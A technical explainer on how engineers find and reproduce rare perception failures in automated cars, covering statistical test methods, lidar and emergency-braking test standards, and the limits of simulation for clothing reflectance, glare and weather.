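In simulation, testers can make rare conditions as common as they like. The number of failures then no longer matches the number on real roads, and importance sampling corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. After n runs, the estimated failure rate is

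rate = (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where F is 1 if the car fails in that run and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio p/q is the weight, and it is small for scenes that the test shows more often than real traffic does.

Suppose a dark coat, a wet road and dusk coincide in one of every 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the car fails in 10% of those encounters and no others. Its overall failure rate is then one per 100,000 encounters. A tester who simulates 1,000 encounters chosen at random has only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure.

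Now the tester puts the combination in half of the runs. Each run with the combination has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. About 50 of the 1,000 runs end in failure, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, again one per 100,000. The typical error is about 14% of that rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million runs to be as precise.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the probabilities the tester assumes. If the three conditions coincide five times as often as assumed, the estimated failure rate is five times too low. The tester also has to know roughly where the car fails. Suppose the car also has trouble with pedestrians carrying cardboard, who appear in one of every 1,000 real encounters but only one of every 100,000 test runs. Each run with such a pedestrian then has a weight of 100. A test of 1,000 runs will probably contain none, so the tester won't learn of the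 weakness. If one does appear and the car fails, that run alone raises the estimated failure rate to 10%.

The formula works for any scene with a known probability, so testers can use it for clothing and light as well as traffic. But the simulator then also has to reproduce how clothing and light affect the sensors. Much of the research on automated driving has instead varied how other vehicles behave, for example how closely they cut in.

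### Adaptive stress testing

A tester who doesn't know where the car fails can use software to search for failures. One such method is adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2015 for systems that prevent collisions between aircraft. In a driving simulation, the software controls the disturbances, such as a pedestrian's sudden change of speed, and looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure. It gets a penalty if the run ends safely and a score of ln P for each disturbance, where P is the disturbance's probability.

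For example, a car might crash after three disturbances that each have a probability of 0.1, or after one with a probability of 0.0001. The three score −6.9 in total and the single one scores −9.2, so the search ranks the three higher, as their combined probability is ten times as high. This suits edge cases in which each condition is fairly common and only the combination is rare.

Koren and colleagues applied the method in 2018 to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. Their software controlled the pedestrians' movements and added errors to the car's measurements of them. Those errors can stand in for poor perception, but the test doesn't show what clothing or lighting would cause them. In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), Delecki and colleagues modeled one physical cause by adding simulated bad weather to real lidar recordings, and searched for likely failures in tracking and prediction. They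 didn't vary the reflectance of people's clothes.

Adaptive stress testing finds a likely sequence of events that leads to a failure, but it doesn't estimate how often the car fails. A thousand less likely sequences might together cause more crashes than the one it finds.

### Dense reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. It could learn to steer simulated vehicles in ways that expose a driving system's weaknesses, but most moments of driving involve no danger, so nearly all the training data would be useless for this purpose. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Nature*, removed the uneventful moments and joined the critical ones together. They call the method dense reinforcement learning because the remaining data are dense with useful information.

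The trained vehicles drive normally most of the time but may make a dangerous manoeuvre at critical moments. Importance weights correct the crash rate for how much more often such manoeuvres happen in the test than in real traffic. Feng and colleagues reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A result that would normally take 275 million miles would then take 2,750 to 275,000 miles.

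The speed-up applies only to the kinds of crash the test can produce. Feng and colleagues varied the behaviour of surrounding traffic but not clothing, surfaces or light. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks among virtual vehicles, so the tests measured how the car responded to traffic more than how well it detected it. A car that did very well in this test could still fail to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk.

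The same idea might work for perception if software chose the clothing and light instead of the other vehicles' manoeuvres. Testers would need a realistic probability for each combination and a simulator that reproduces its effect on every sensor. Both are harder to obtain than records of how people drive.

### Searching for triggering conditions

Experts can also reason from a sensor's known weaknesses to the conditions that expose them, as in the earlier example of glare. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) points out that two traditional methods rest on assumptions that don't suit this task. Failure mode and effects analysis considers one failure at a time, and fault tree analysis assumes that the basic causes are independent. An expert who uses either method could easily underestimate a combination such as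 a low sun and a wet road.

*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2021) proposes combining experts' knowledge with data. Experts first draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each effect. They might connect rain and partly hidden vehicles to missed detections by lidar. Recorded data supply the probabilities, including those for combinations of causes. A statistical test then picks out scenes that fit the network poorly, and experts examine them for a cause missing from the diagram. They add any cause they find and repeat the test.

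In an invented example, the network predicts that the lidar system misses 2% of fully visible cars in dry weather. In 200 such scenes from one district, the system should miss about 4 cars, but it misses 12. If the 2% rate were correct, a result at least this extreme would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such sets of scenes, so these scenes are worth examining. A tester who checks 1,000 districts should still expect about one false lead by chance.

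Adee applied the method to a lidar system that detects vehicles. The original network linked missed detections to weather, reflections, and vehicles that were partly hidden or cut off at the edge of the view. The search added dense traffic as a triggering condition. Experts also found cars loaded on a trailer, as well as labeling errors that may explain some of the system's apparent mistakes.

This method can reveal causes that experts didn't think of at first, which a purely theoretical analysis can't do. But it needs labelled recordings in which the failure occurs often enough for the statistical test to detect it. Adee lists rare events among the method's limitations. If a dark coat, a wet road and dusk appear together only twice in the data, the network's probability for that combination won't be reliable.

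### Scenarios from language models

Testers still want more variety than these methods provide. One respondent to the practitioner survey *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* asked for more combinations of extreme situations, such as a pedestrian suddenly crossing the road in a blizzard.

In the survey, 58.9% of responses cited a lack of diverse corner cases. The published percentages fit 43 of 73 responses, 23 from industry and 20 from research institutes. But the paper reports 27 follow-up participants, so it may have counted the same person several times, and the figure doesn't mean that most of the 100 people surveyed made this complaint. Companies and researchers seem to agree about the problem but use different methods to address it. For tests of individual modules, search-based methods were more common in research institutes. For tests of the whole driving system, about 72%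 of participants relied on experts' knowledge, and most of those were from industry.

Testers can use large language models to generate more scenarios quickly. A tester can give the model a crash report and the limits of the operational design domain, then ask for variations. The model writes each one as structured text, which other software converts into a simulator file. If the car handles the scene easily, the tester can return the result to the model and ask for a harder version.

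In the 2025 survey, 76% of the responses about generating scenarios with language models (apparently 16 of 21) described the scenarios as inaccurate. Some were physically impossible, such as one in which a car went from 0 to 100 mph instantly. Others had traffic lights that changed unpredictably, or a vehicle that stopped at a junction while the text still described it as moving. One respondent had to correct and recheck a scenario repeatedly before it was usable.

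Language models have improved a lot since then, and software can reject many of these errors automatically. A check on acceleration would catch the car that reaches 100 mph instantly. It is harder to check whether a scenario is likely. A model can write a thousand unusual scenes, but without their real-world probabilities, a tester can't tell how much each scene matters or use the scenes in importance sampling.

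Written scenarios also tend to leave out surface properties. To test perception on a scene with a dark coat, testers have to specify the coat's reflectance for each sensor, how wet it is and where the light comes from.

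## How edge cases are reproduced on test tracks and in simulation

After testers specify a coat's reflectance, its wetness and the light around it, they can reproduce these conditions using either a dummy on a test track or software that calculates what each sensor would receive.

### What a physical test has to control

Repeated runs are comparable only if the dummy returns the same energy to each sensor every time. For lidar, testers have to measure the clothing's reflectance at the laser's wavelength. If one black coat reflects 8% of the laser light and its replacement reflects 12%, the echo becomes 50% stronger even though the coats look alike. A target as narrow as the panels in the SPIE benchmark can also fall between two lidar beams. Foam and cloth let most radar waves through, so manufacturers add conductive material until the dummy's radar cross-section is close to a person's.

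To test cameras, testers have to control the light on the dummy and on the road behind it. A matt surface with reflectance ρ under an illuminance of E lux has a luminance of ρE/π candelas per square metre. Under 10 lux, a coat that reflects 5% of the light has a luminance of 0.159 candelas per square metre, and a wet road that reflects 5.5% has a luminance of 0.175. If a lamp adds 1 lux to the coat but none to the road, the two become equally bright.

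Low sun is hard to reproduce across repeated outdoor tests because the sun moves about 15 degrees an hour. A dozen runs at ten-minute intervals take nearly two hours, and by then a low sun has set or climbed out of the camera's view. Fog is also hard to keep steady. If it is 20% denser than planned, with an extinction coefficient of 0.036 per metre instead of 0.03, a lidar echo from 40 metres away is 38% weaker than planned. Sprinklers can match the amount of water in a rain shower without matching its drop size, which affects how rain scatters light.

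### A reference object with a part that sensors should miss

Laboratories can compare sensors more easily if they all use the same object. *Design and Validation of Edge Case Test Artifact* (Schaefer, Sotubadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test object that researchers at NIST and Michigan Technological University developed for lidar and radar. Its detectable component reflects at least 7.47 times as much radar energy as its undetectable component and produces at least 1.92 times as many lidar points.

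Radar range depends on the fourth root of the reflected energy, so a ratio of 7.47 extends it by a factor of about 1.65. If a radar can just detect the weaker component at 30 metres, it should detect the stronger one at about 50. A tester could place the object at 40 metres and expect the radar to detect only the stronger component.

The lidar ratio sets a smaller margin between the detectable and undetectable components. If the detectable component returns 20 points, the undetectable one may return as many as 10, and software that needs only five will detect both. Whether a component is undetectable therefore depends on the sensor, the distance and the software.

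Schaefer and colleagues also tested the object outdoors and in misaligned positions, and they present misalignment as its potential weakness. Turning any object that relies on surfaces reflecting energy in a particular direction changes its echo. Testers would have to record the object's angle as well as its distance, or they could mistake the effects of misalignment for poor sensor performance.

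### Combining rain, movement and worn sensors

Testers can't use a stationary object to measure how movement affects a sensor. *A Method for the Characterization of Perception Sensors* (Stowe, Beale et al., 27th Enhanced Safety of Vehicles conference, 2023) describes tests that combine movement with rain, changing light and damaged sensor covers. In the first manoeuvre, the test car drops back from another car and then catches up. In the second, it weaves towards a parked car. In the third, it stands still while another car drives in a circle. Satellite positioning on both cars gives the true distance between them.

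The team proposes starting with two to four levels of each condition, looking for interactions between conditions, and then adding levels where the results change fastest. The table shows the greatest distance at which each sensor detected the other car.

| Sensor | Data sheet | Measured, dry | Measured, rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera with object-detection software | 250 m | 133.3 m | 116.3 m |
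| 32-beam lidar | 100 m | 37.5 m | 29.2 m |
| Solid-state lidar | 600 m | 145.0 m | 113.7 m |
| 24 GHz short-range radar | 95 m | 98.0 m | 24.8 m |
| 77 GHz short-range radar | 64 m | 66.4 m | 66.2 m |
| 77 GHz long-range radar, wide view | 100 m | 102.2 m | 100.5 m |
| 77 GHz long-range radar, narrow view | 250 m | 203.2 m | 203.2 m |

On a dry track, the camera and both lidars fell short of their data-sheet range by much more than they then lost in rain. According to the paper's text, rain cut the range of all nine sensors by at least 10%, but its table shows a loss of less than 2% for the 77 GHz radars. The 24 GHz radar lost three quarters of its range. It outputs processed objects instead of raw points, so its tracking software may have caused the loss.

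The tests also showed that the other car's sideways position had little effect on the camera's distance error in dry weather but did affect it in rain. The lidar showed no such pattern. At dusk, oncoming headlights measurably changed one lidar's distance accuracy. A tester who assumes that visible light affects only cameras would not check for this. The solid-state lidar returned very few points after its cover was heavily sandblasted.

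These ranges are optimistic for a complete system. The researchers used the satellite positions to identify which lidar points belonged to the other car, but a detector on the road has to find the car without them. The target was a car, so the table doesn't show how far away the sensors could detect a person.

### The draft ISO test for lidars

Lidar data sheets would be easier to compare if manufacturers measured range the same way. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test method for automotive lidar* (2026), a draft of standard 13228 dated 12 January, sets out a common method. Its range test uses a flat target with 10% reflectance, facing the lidar, in air with a visibility of more than 20 kilometres. The draft recommends lighting the target at 75,000 to 100,000 lux, close to full sun, so the test combines a dark surface with strong background light.

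Testers must calibrate the target at the laser's wavelength and keep its reflectance within 2% of the required value. If the 2% means percentage points, a "10%" target could reflect from 8% to 12%, and the ranges measured by two compliant laboratories could differ by about 22%.

The draft also leaves the required probability of detection blank. A manufacturer can quote the distance at which half of the expected points appear or the distance at which 90% do, as long as it records the choice. The test does not cover the darkest surfaces either. By the square-root rule, a lidar that detects the 10% target at 100 metres would detect a black car that reflects 4% at only about 63 metres.

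To test for blooming, a tester moves a retroreflective target away from the lidar and counts the false points around its edge. The area around the target must be clear, so the test doesn't include a dark object beside the bright one. A lidar could produce few false points and still fail to detect a child next to a road sign. The test for ghost points leaves out reflections from the road surface, rain, and water or dust thrown up by traffic. These exclusions make the results repeatable but remove most of what makes a wet road difficult.

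### Official night braking tests

Government tests of whole cars have similar gaps. The US rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), requires a car to warn the driver and then brake without hitting a pedestrian mannequin, by day and in the dark. Testers run the dark tests with low beams and again with high beams.

| Condition | What the US rule specifies | What it leaves out |
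|---|---|---|
| Light, without the car's own lamps | 0.2 lux or less, or 2,000 lux or more | Dusk, dawn and street lighting |
| Sun | No driving towards or away from a low sun | Glare, and a pedestrian lit from behind |
| Weather and road | Dry road, no rain or fog | Wet asphalt, spray and poor visibility |
| Sensors | Free of dirt and other obstructions | Dirty or wet sensor covers |
| Surroundings | No overhead structures, and mostly clear on both sides | Bright signs near the pedestrian |
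| Pedestrian | One specified adult mannequin and one child | Changes of clothing, including reflective strips |

The gap between the rule's two light settings covers all of dusk. On a clear evening, daylight falls from around 400 lux at sunset to about 3 lux when the sun is 6 degrees below the horizon. The 10 and 20 lux of street light in the IIHS clothing study also fall within the gap. The rule's tests with a vehicle ahead take place only in daylight.

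The legal duty to brake covers only the listed conditions, so a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian at dusk on a wet road could still comply. The rule does require the system to detect blocked sensors and alert the driver. It also includes a test for false braking, in which the car drives over a harmless steel plate, 25 millimetres thick, that radar can detect.

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal on 24 November 2026 to move the main deadline for these requirements from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency's preliminary tests found that model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. NHTSA argues that carmakers need the time to make the systems reliable, and it has asked for data on unwanted braking. Cars that struggle on a dry track with clean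 sensors are unlikely to do better on a wet street. In a separate notice, NHTSA (2025) postponed adding pedestrian braking to its consumer rating programme from model year 2026 to 2027.

In Europe, the rating programme Euro NCAP has tested pedestrian braking at night since 2018, with some tests under street lamps, so it covers some of the light levels that the US rule omits. The UN's braking regulation, No. 152, originally specified daylight for its pedestrian tests. The required scenarios in both still leave out the reflective workwear used in ADAC's October test.

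### Editing images and sensor data

Simulation can fill such gaps cheaply, and the simplest kind starts from a recorded image. Software lowers the brightness, blurs the picture or adds artificial snow, and the tester checks whether the detector still works. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) found 38 kinds of edit in the literature. They tested 32 of them on two driver-assistance networks, one that labels the parts of a street scene and one that steers and controls speed, and all 32 exposed failures.

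Lambertenghi and colleagues set the strength of each edit by eye. They increased it until they could no longer understand the scene, took the last understandable version as the maximum, and divided the range into five steps. A failure at level 4 therefore can't be converted into a visibility in metres or a light level in lux. They acknowledge that many of the edits don't represent natural conditions, although retraining on them helped the networks cope with new surroundings.

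These edits change pixels without using any information about surface materials. Lowering the brightness of a daytime photograph darkens a coat and its reflective strips by the same factor, so the strips might stay ten times as bright as the coat. Under real headlights, they can be more than a thousand times as bright. Artificial fog that reduces contrast evenly also doesn't account for distance, unlike the fog in the ALONSO study, which used estimated distances. At best, simple edits make reflectance, retroreflection and glare look plausible without reproducing them accurately.

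Testers can also alter the sensor data directly. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, Expósito Jiménez, Macher and Watzenig (2024) removed every lidar point beyond a chosen distance to imitate poor visibility. The vehicle never hit the obstacle when the range was 45 metres or more, but it hit it in 66% of runs at 30 metres and in every run at 20 metres. In a second test, they added noise. Moderate amounts caused hazardous behaviour in every run but no collisions, while the largest amount also caused collisions.

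The exact distances depend on the assumed speed and braking rate. The paper lists a maximum speed of 80 km/h and a minimum braking rate of 4.5 metres per second squared, which would give a stopping distance of about 55 metres. A vehicle that never crashed with 45 metres of range must have been travelling more slowly or braking harder.

Injecting faults shows what happens once a sensor's range has dropped, but not which scene would make it drop. The lidar equation can partly predict that. In the earlier example, the lidar detected a surface with 10% reflectance at up to about 33 metres in fog, close to the range at which the crashes began. But cropping removes all distant objects equally, whereas real fog hides a dark coat first and may leave a road sign visible. The method doesn't model reflectance, retroreflection or glare, so a tester has to calculate their effects separately. Expósito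 Jiménez and colleagues add that simulated weather must affect all the car's sensors at the same time and in equal detail.

### Tracing light through a virtual street

Physically based ray tracing calculates these effects from the materials in the scene. Software follows the paths along which light could travel from the sun, street lamps and headlights to the camera. At each surface, it applies

L_out = L_emitted + ∫ f(in, out) × L_in × cos θ dω

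L_in is the light arriving from one direction, θ is the angle between that direction and a line perpendicular to the surface, and the integral adds up the contributions from all incoming directions. The function f describes what fraction of the light from each direction leaves towards the camera. It is the same in all directions for a matt coat, has a sharp peak at the mirror angle for a puddle, and has a peak back towards the headlights for a reflective strip.

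Simulated reflectance and retroreflection are physically realistic if the function describing how a surface reflects light comes from measurements. The same method works for lidar if that function is measured at the laser's wavelength. Radar simulation must also track each wave's phase, because echoes that travel along different paths can cancel each other.

Measuring a material's reflectance function f takes much more work than choosing a colour. In steps of 10 degrees, a tester has to measure a uniform cloth at about 1,458 combinations of incoming and outgoing angles (9 × 9 × 18), then repeat them for each wavelength and again with the cloth wet. That grid is still too coarse for a reflective strip, whose peak in reflected light may be only a degree or two wide.

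Many simulators simplify how materials reflect light. A typical game-engine material has values for red, green and blue colour and for roughness, but none for near-infrared reflectance or retroreflection. In CARLA's standard lidar model, the strength of an echo depends on distance but not on material, so a black coat and a road sign at the same distance return equal echoes. A tester could therefore run thousands of clothing tests with this model and find no effect on the lidar.

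Simulating glare takes another step, because ray tracing usually stops at the lens. The simulator must then spread the light as a real lens does, apply the sensor's limits and add noise. If a developer measures this spread on the actual camera, the simulated glare is also based on physics, whereas an artist's flare effect only looks plausible.

Correct geometry alone doesn't make a simulated scene look real. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) matched virtual scenes closely to real ones but still found a clear visual difference, which it attributes to rendering limits.

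### Rebuilding recorded drives

With neural reconstruction, developers don't have to build a virtual street by hand. They train a model on the images and lidar scans from one drive until it can reproduce them. The model can then calculate what the sensors would have recorded from a slightly different position, for instance if the car had swerved.

The model learns how bright each surface looked during the drive, and usually doesn't separate the surface's reflectance from the light that fell on it. A coat recorded at noon therefore keeps its noon lighting in the simulation. Reflections and bright signs can be accurate near the recorded path because they come from measurements. If the tester moves the sun or switches on headlights, the model has no measurements of how the scene would look. Any glare that formed in the camera during recording also becomes part of the simulated scene.

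Reconstructions can include lidar echo strength and missing echoes, which determine whether a dark object disappears from the lidar data. In a comparison in *SaLF* (2025), NeuRAD correctly predicted whether a laser beam would return an echo 96.2% of the time, compared with 91.0% for an older method, UniSim. These figures are averages over whole scenes. A pedestrian at 40 metres may account for only about 20 of many thousands of beams, so a model could get all 20 wrong without visibly changing its score.

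### Generative world models

Generative world models learn from large amounts of video how scenes look and change, and can then produce new scenes without a recording of them. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates matching camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. The company argues that reconstructions break down when the simulated route is too far from the recorded one, but that its model stays realistic.

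That is an advantage for rare objects and unusual traffic, but it is less convincing for materials. Waymo adapted knowledge from ordinary video to produce lidar data, but ordinary video doesn't record near-infrared light, so the model has to infer how much laser light a black coat reflects. The same problem arises when the model converts dashcam footage into a simulation that, according to Waymo, shows how its system "would see that exact scene". The simulated objects may be in the right positions, but their echo strengths may be typical values from other scenes.

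The Decoder noted that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with the announcement. The company may have run such tests privately, but outsiders have no basis for assuming that the model's simulated reflectance, retroreflection or glare is more than plausible.

Public benchmarks for such models rarely measure light. *WorldLens* (2025) asks people to judge whether reflections, glare and shadows change smoothly as the camera moves, so a reflective strip that is a hundred times too dim would pass if it stayed that dim throughout. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) uses physical measurements of collisions, not light, and finds notable errors in both small and large models.

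*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes systems that combine the two approaches, using a physics simulator to keep the scene physically correct and a generator to make it look realistic. The order of these steps matters for perception tests, because a generator that repaints the image after the simulator has calculated the light could brighten a dark coat enough for the detector to find it.

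### Comparing real and simulated failures

To find out whether a simulator is good enough, a developer records real scenes, recreates each one virtually and runs the same detector on both. Comparing only the total number of misses can be misleading. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 20 of 100 real scenes and in 20 of the simulated copies. If only four of those misses occur in the same scenes, the simulator has reproduced the miss rate but predicts individual failures no better than chance.

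*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) compared 53 rendered scenes with recreations in a real car, which used objects such as a phone, a drinks can and a doll in a baby seat. The system tested was right in both versions or wrong in both for 89% of the features compared. One cause of disagreement was a black belt that the system could overlook in simulation because its colour was similar to its surroundings.

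Whether 89% agreement is high depends on how often the system is right. If it were right 90% of the time in both the real and simulated versions, and its errors in one were unrelated to its errors in the other, the two would still agree 82% of the time. The most useful number for a tester is how many of the real failures also appeared in simulation.

In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) compared 96 real images of street scenes with synthetic versions from ten image generators. They ran three networks on every pair, one to predict the steering angle, one to mark the drivable road and one to mark lane lines. For the seven generators that worked properly, the road areas marked in the real and synthetic images overlapped by only 38% to 49% on average. The highest overlap, 58%, came from a generator whose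 images had visibly failed, so a developer who chose a generator by overlap alone would have picked one of the worst.

Safaei and colleagues also checked whether the networks relied on the same parts of each image. Their software looks for the smallest change to an image that shifts the network's output by a set amount, and records where the change was needed. It then compares the resulting maps M:

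D = (1/n) × Σ (M_real − M_synthetic)²

where the sum covers n areas of the image. In 426 of 2,880 cases (15%), the synthetic image scored well on appearance and output, but the network relied on noticeably different evidence. For example, a network might find the road from its texture in the real image and from the edge of the sky in the synthetic one. It could then respond differently when rain changes the texture.

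The 15% depends on ranking the cases against each other, so it isn't an absolute failure rate. For two of the three networks, which generators came out best also depended on the method used to find the decisive evidence. The study is good evidence that matching outputs can have different causes, but its measure isn't yet reliable enough to approve a simulator, and none of the three networks detects pedestrians.

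Other comparisons examine different stages of the system. *SaLF* ran the same driving software on real and reconstructed data from 187 highway sequences and compared the detections, the predicted paths and the car's position at the end of a five-second plan. On all three, its reconstructions gave results closer to the real ones than UniSim's did. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) compares detections from new camera positions, where reconstructions are more likely to go wrong. *Cam2Sim* (2026) checks only whether objects are in the right place, so it does not test how cars reflect light. Over 3,144 frames, its virtual and real scenes overlapped by 85% for roads but 58% for cars.

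All these comparisons require a real recording of the same scene. The rarest combinations have the fewest recordings, and some, such as an elephant in a snowstorm, have none. Testers can record some of the missing scenes on a test track. They could stage the pedestrian at dusk on a wet track, measure the light and the coat's reflectance, and recreate that scene in the simulator before changing anything else.

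### The case for simulation, and what it can omit

Simulation makes large searches practical. The earlier search of about a million combinations would take 20 years on a track, but if each simulated run takes a minute, 1,000 computers can finish it in under 18 hours. Testers can keep the sun's position and the fog's density the same in every run, and nobody is at risk. They can also change only the coat, which makes interactions much easier to measure.

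A simulator includes only the effects that somebody modelled, and more runs don't add the missing ones. Reflective strips defeated two cars in the IIHS study, but a simulator without retroreflection would probably have shown no effect. Even one with accurate strips might have missed the failure if it lacked the camera's automatic exposure or the production car's own software. The track test exposed the failure without anyone having to know its cause. The cause is still unknown, so nobody can say which of these features a simulator would need.

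Physical tests also omit some conditions. Tests under the US rule, for example, use dry roads and clean sensors. But a tester can usually add water or dirt to a track without knowing exactly how it affects the sensors, whereas a simulator needs a model of each effect.

When a simulated car hits a pedestrian, engineers can stage the scene on a track and find out within a day whether the failure is real. They have little reason to stage a scene in which the simulated car stops in time, so a simulator error that produces a false pass can go unnoticed. Testers can reduce this risk by also staging a random sample of the simulated passes, weighted towards scenes with wet surfaces, reflective clothing or a low sun.
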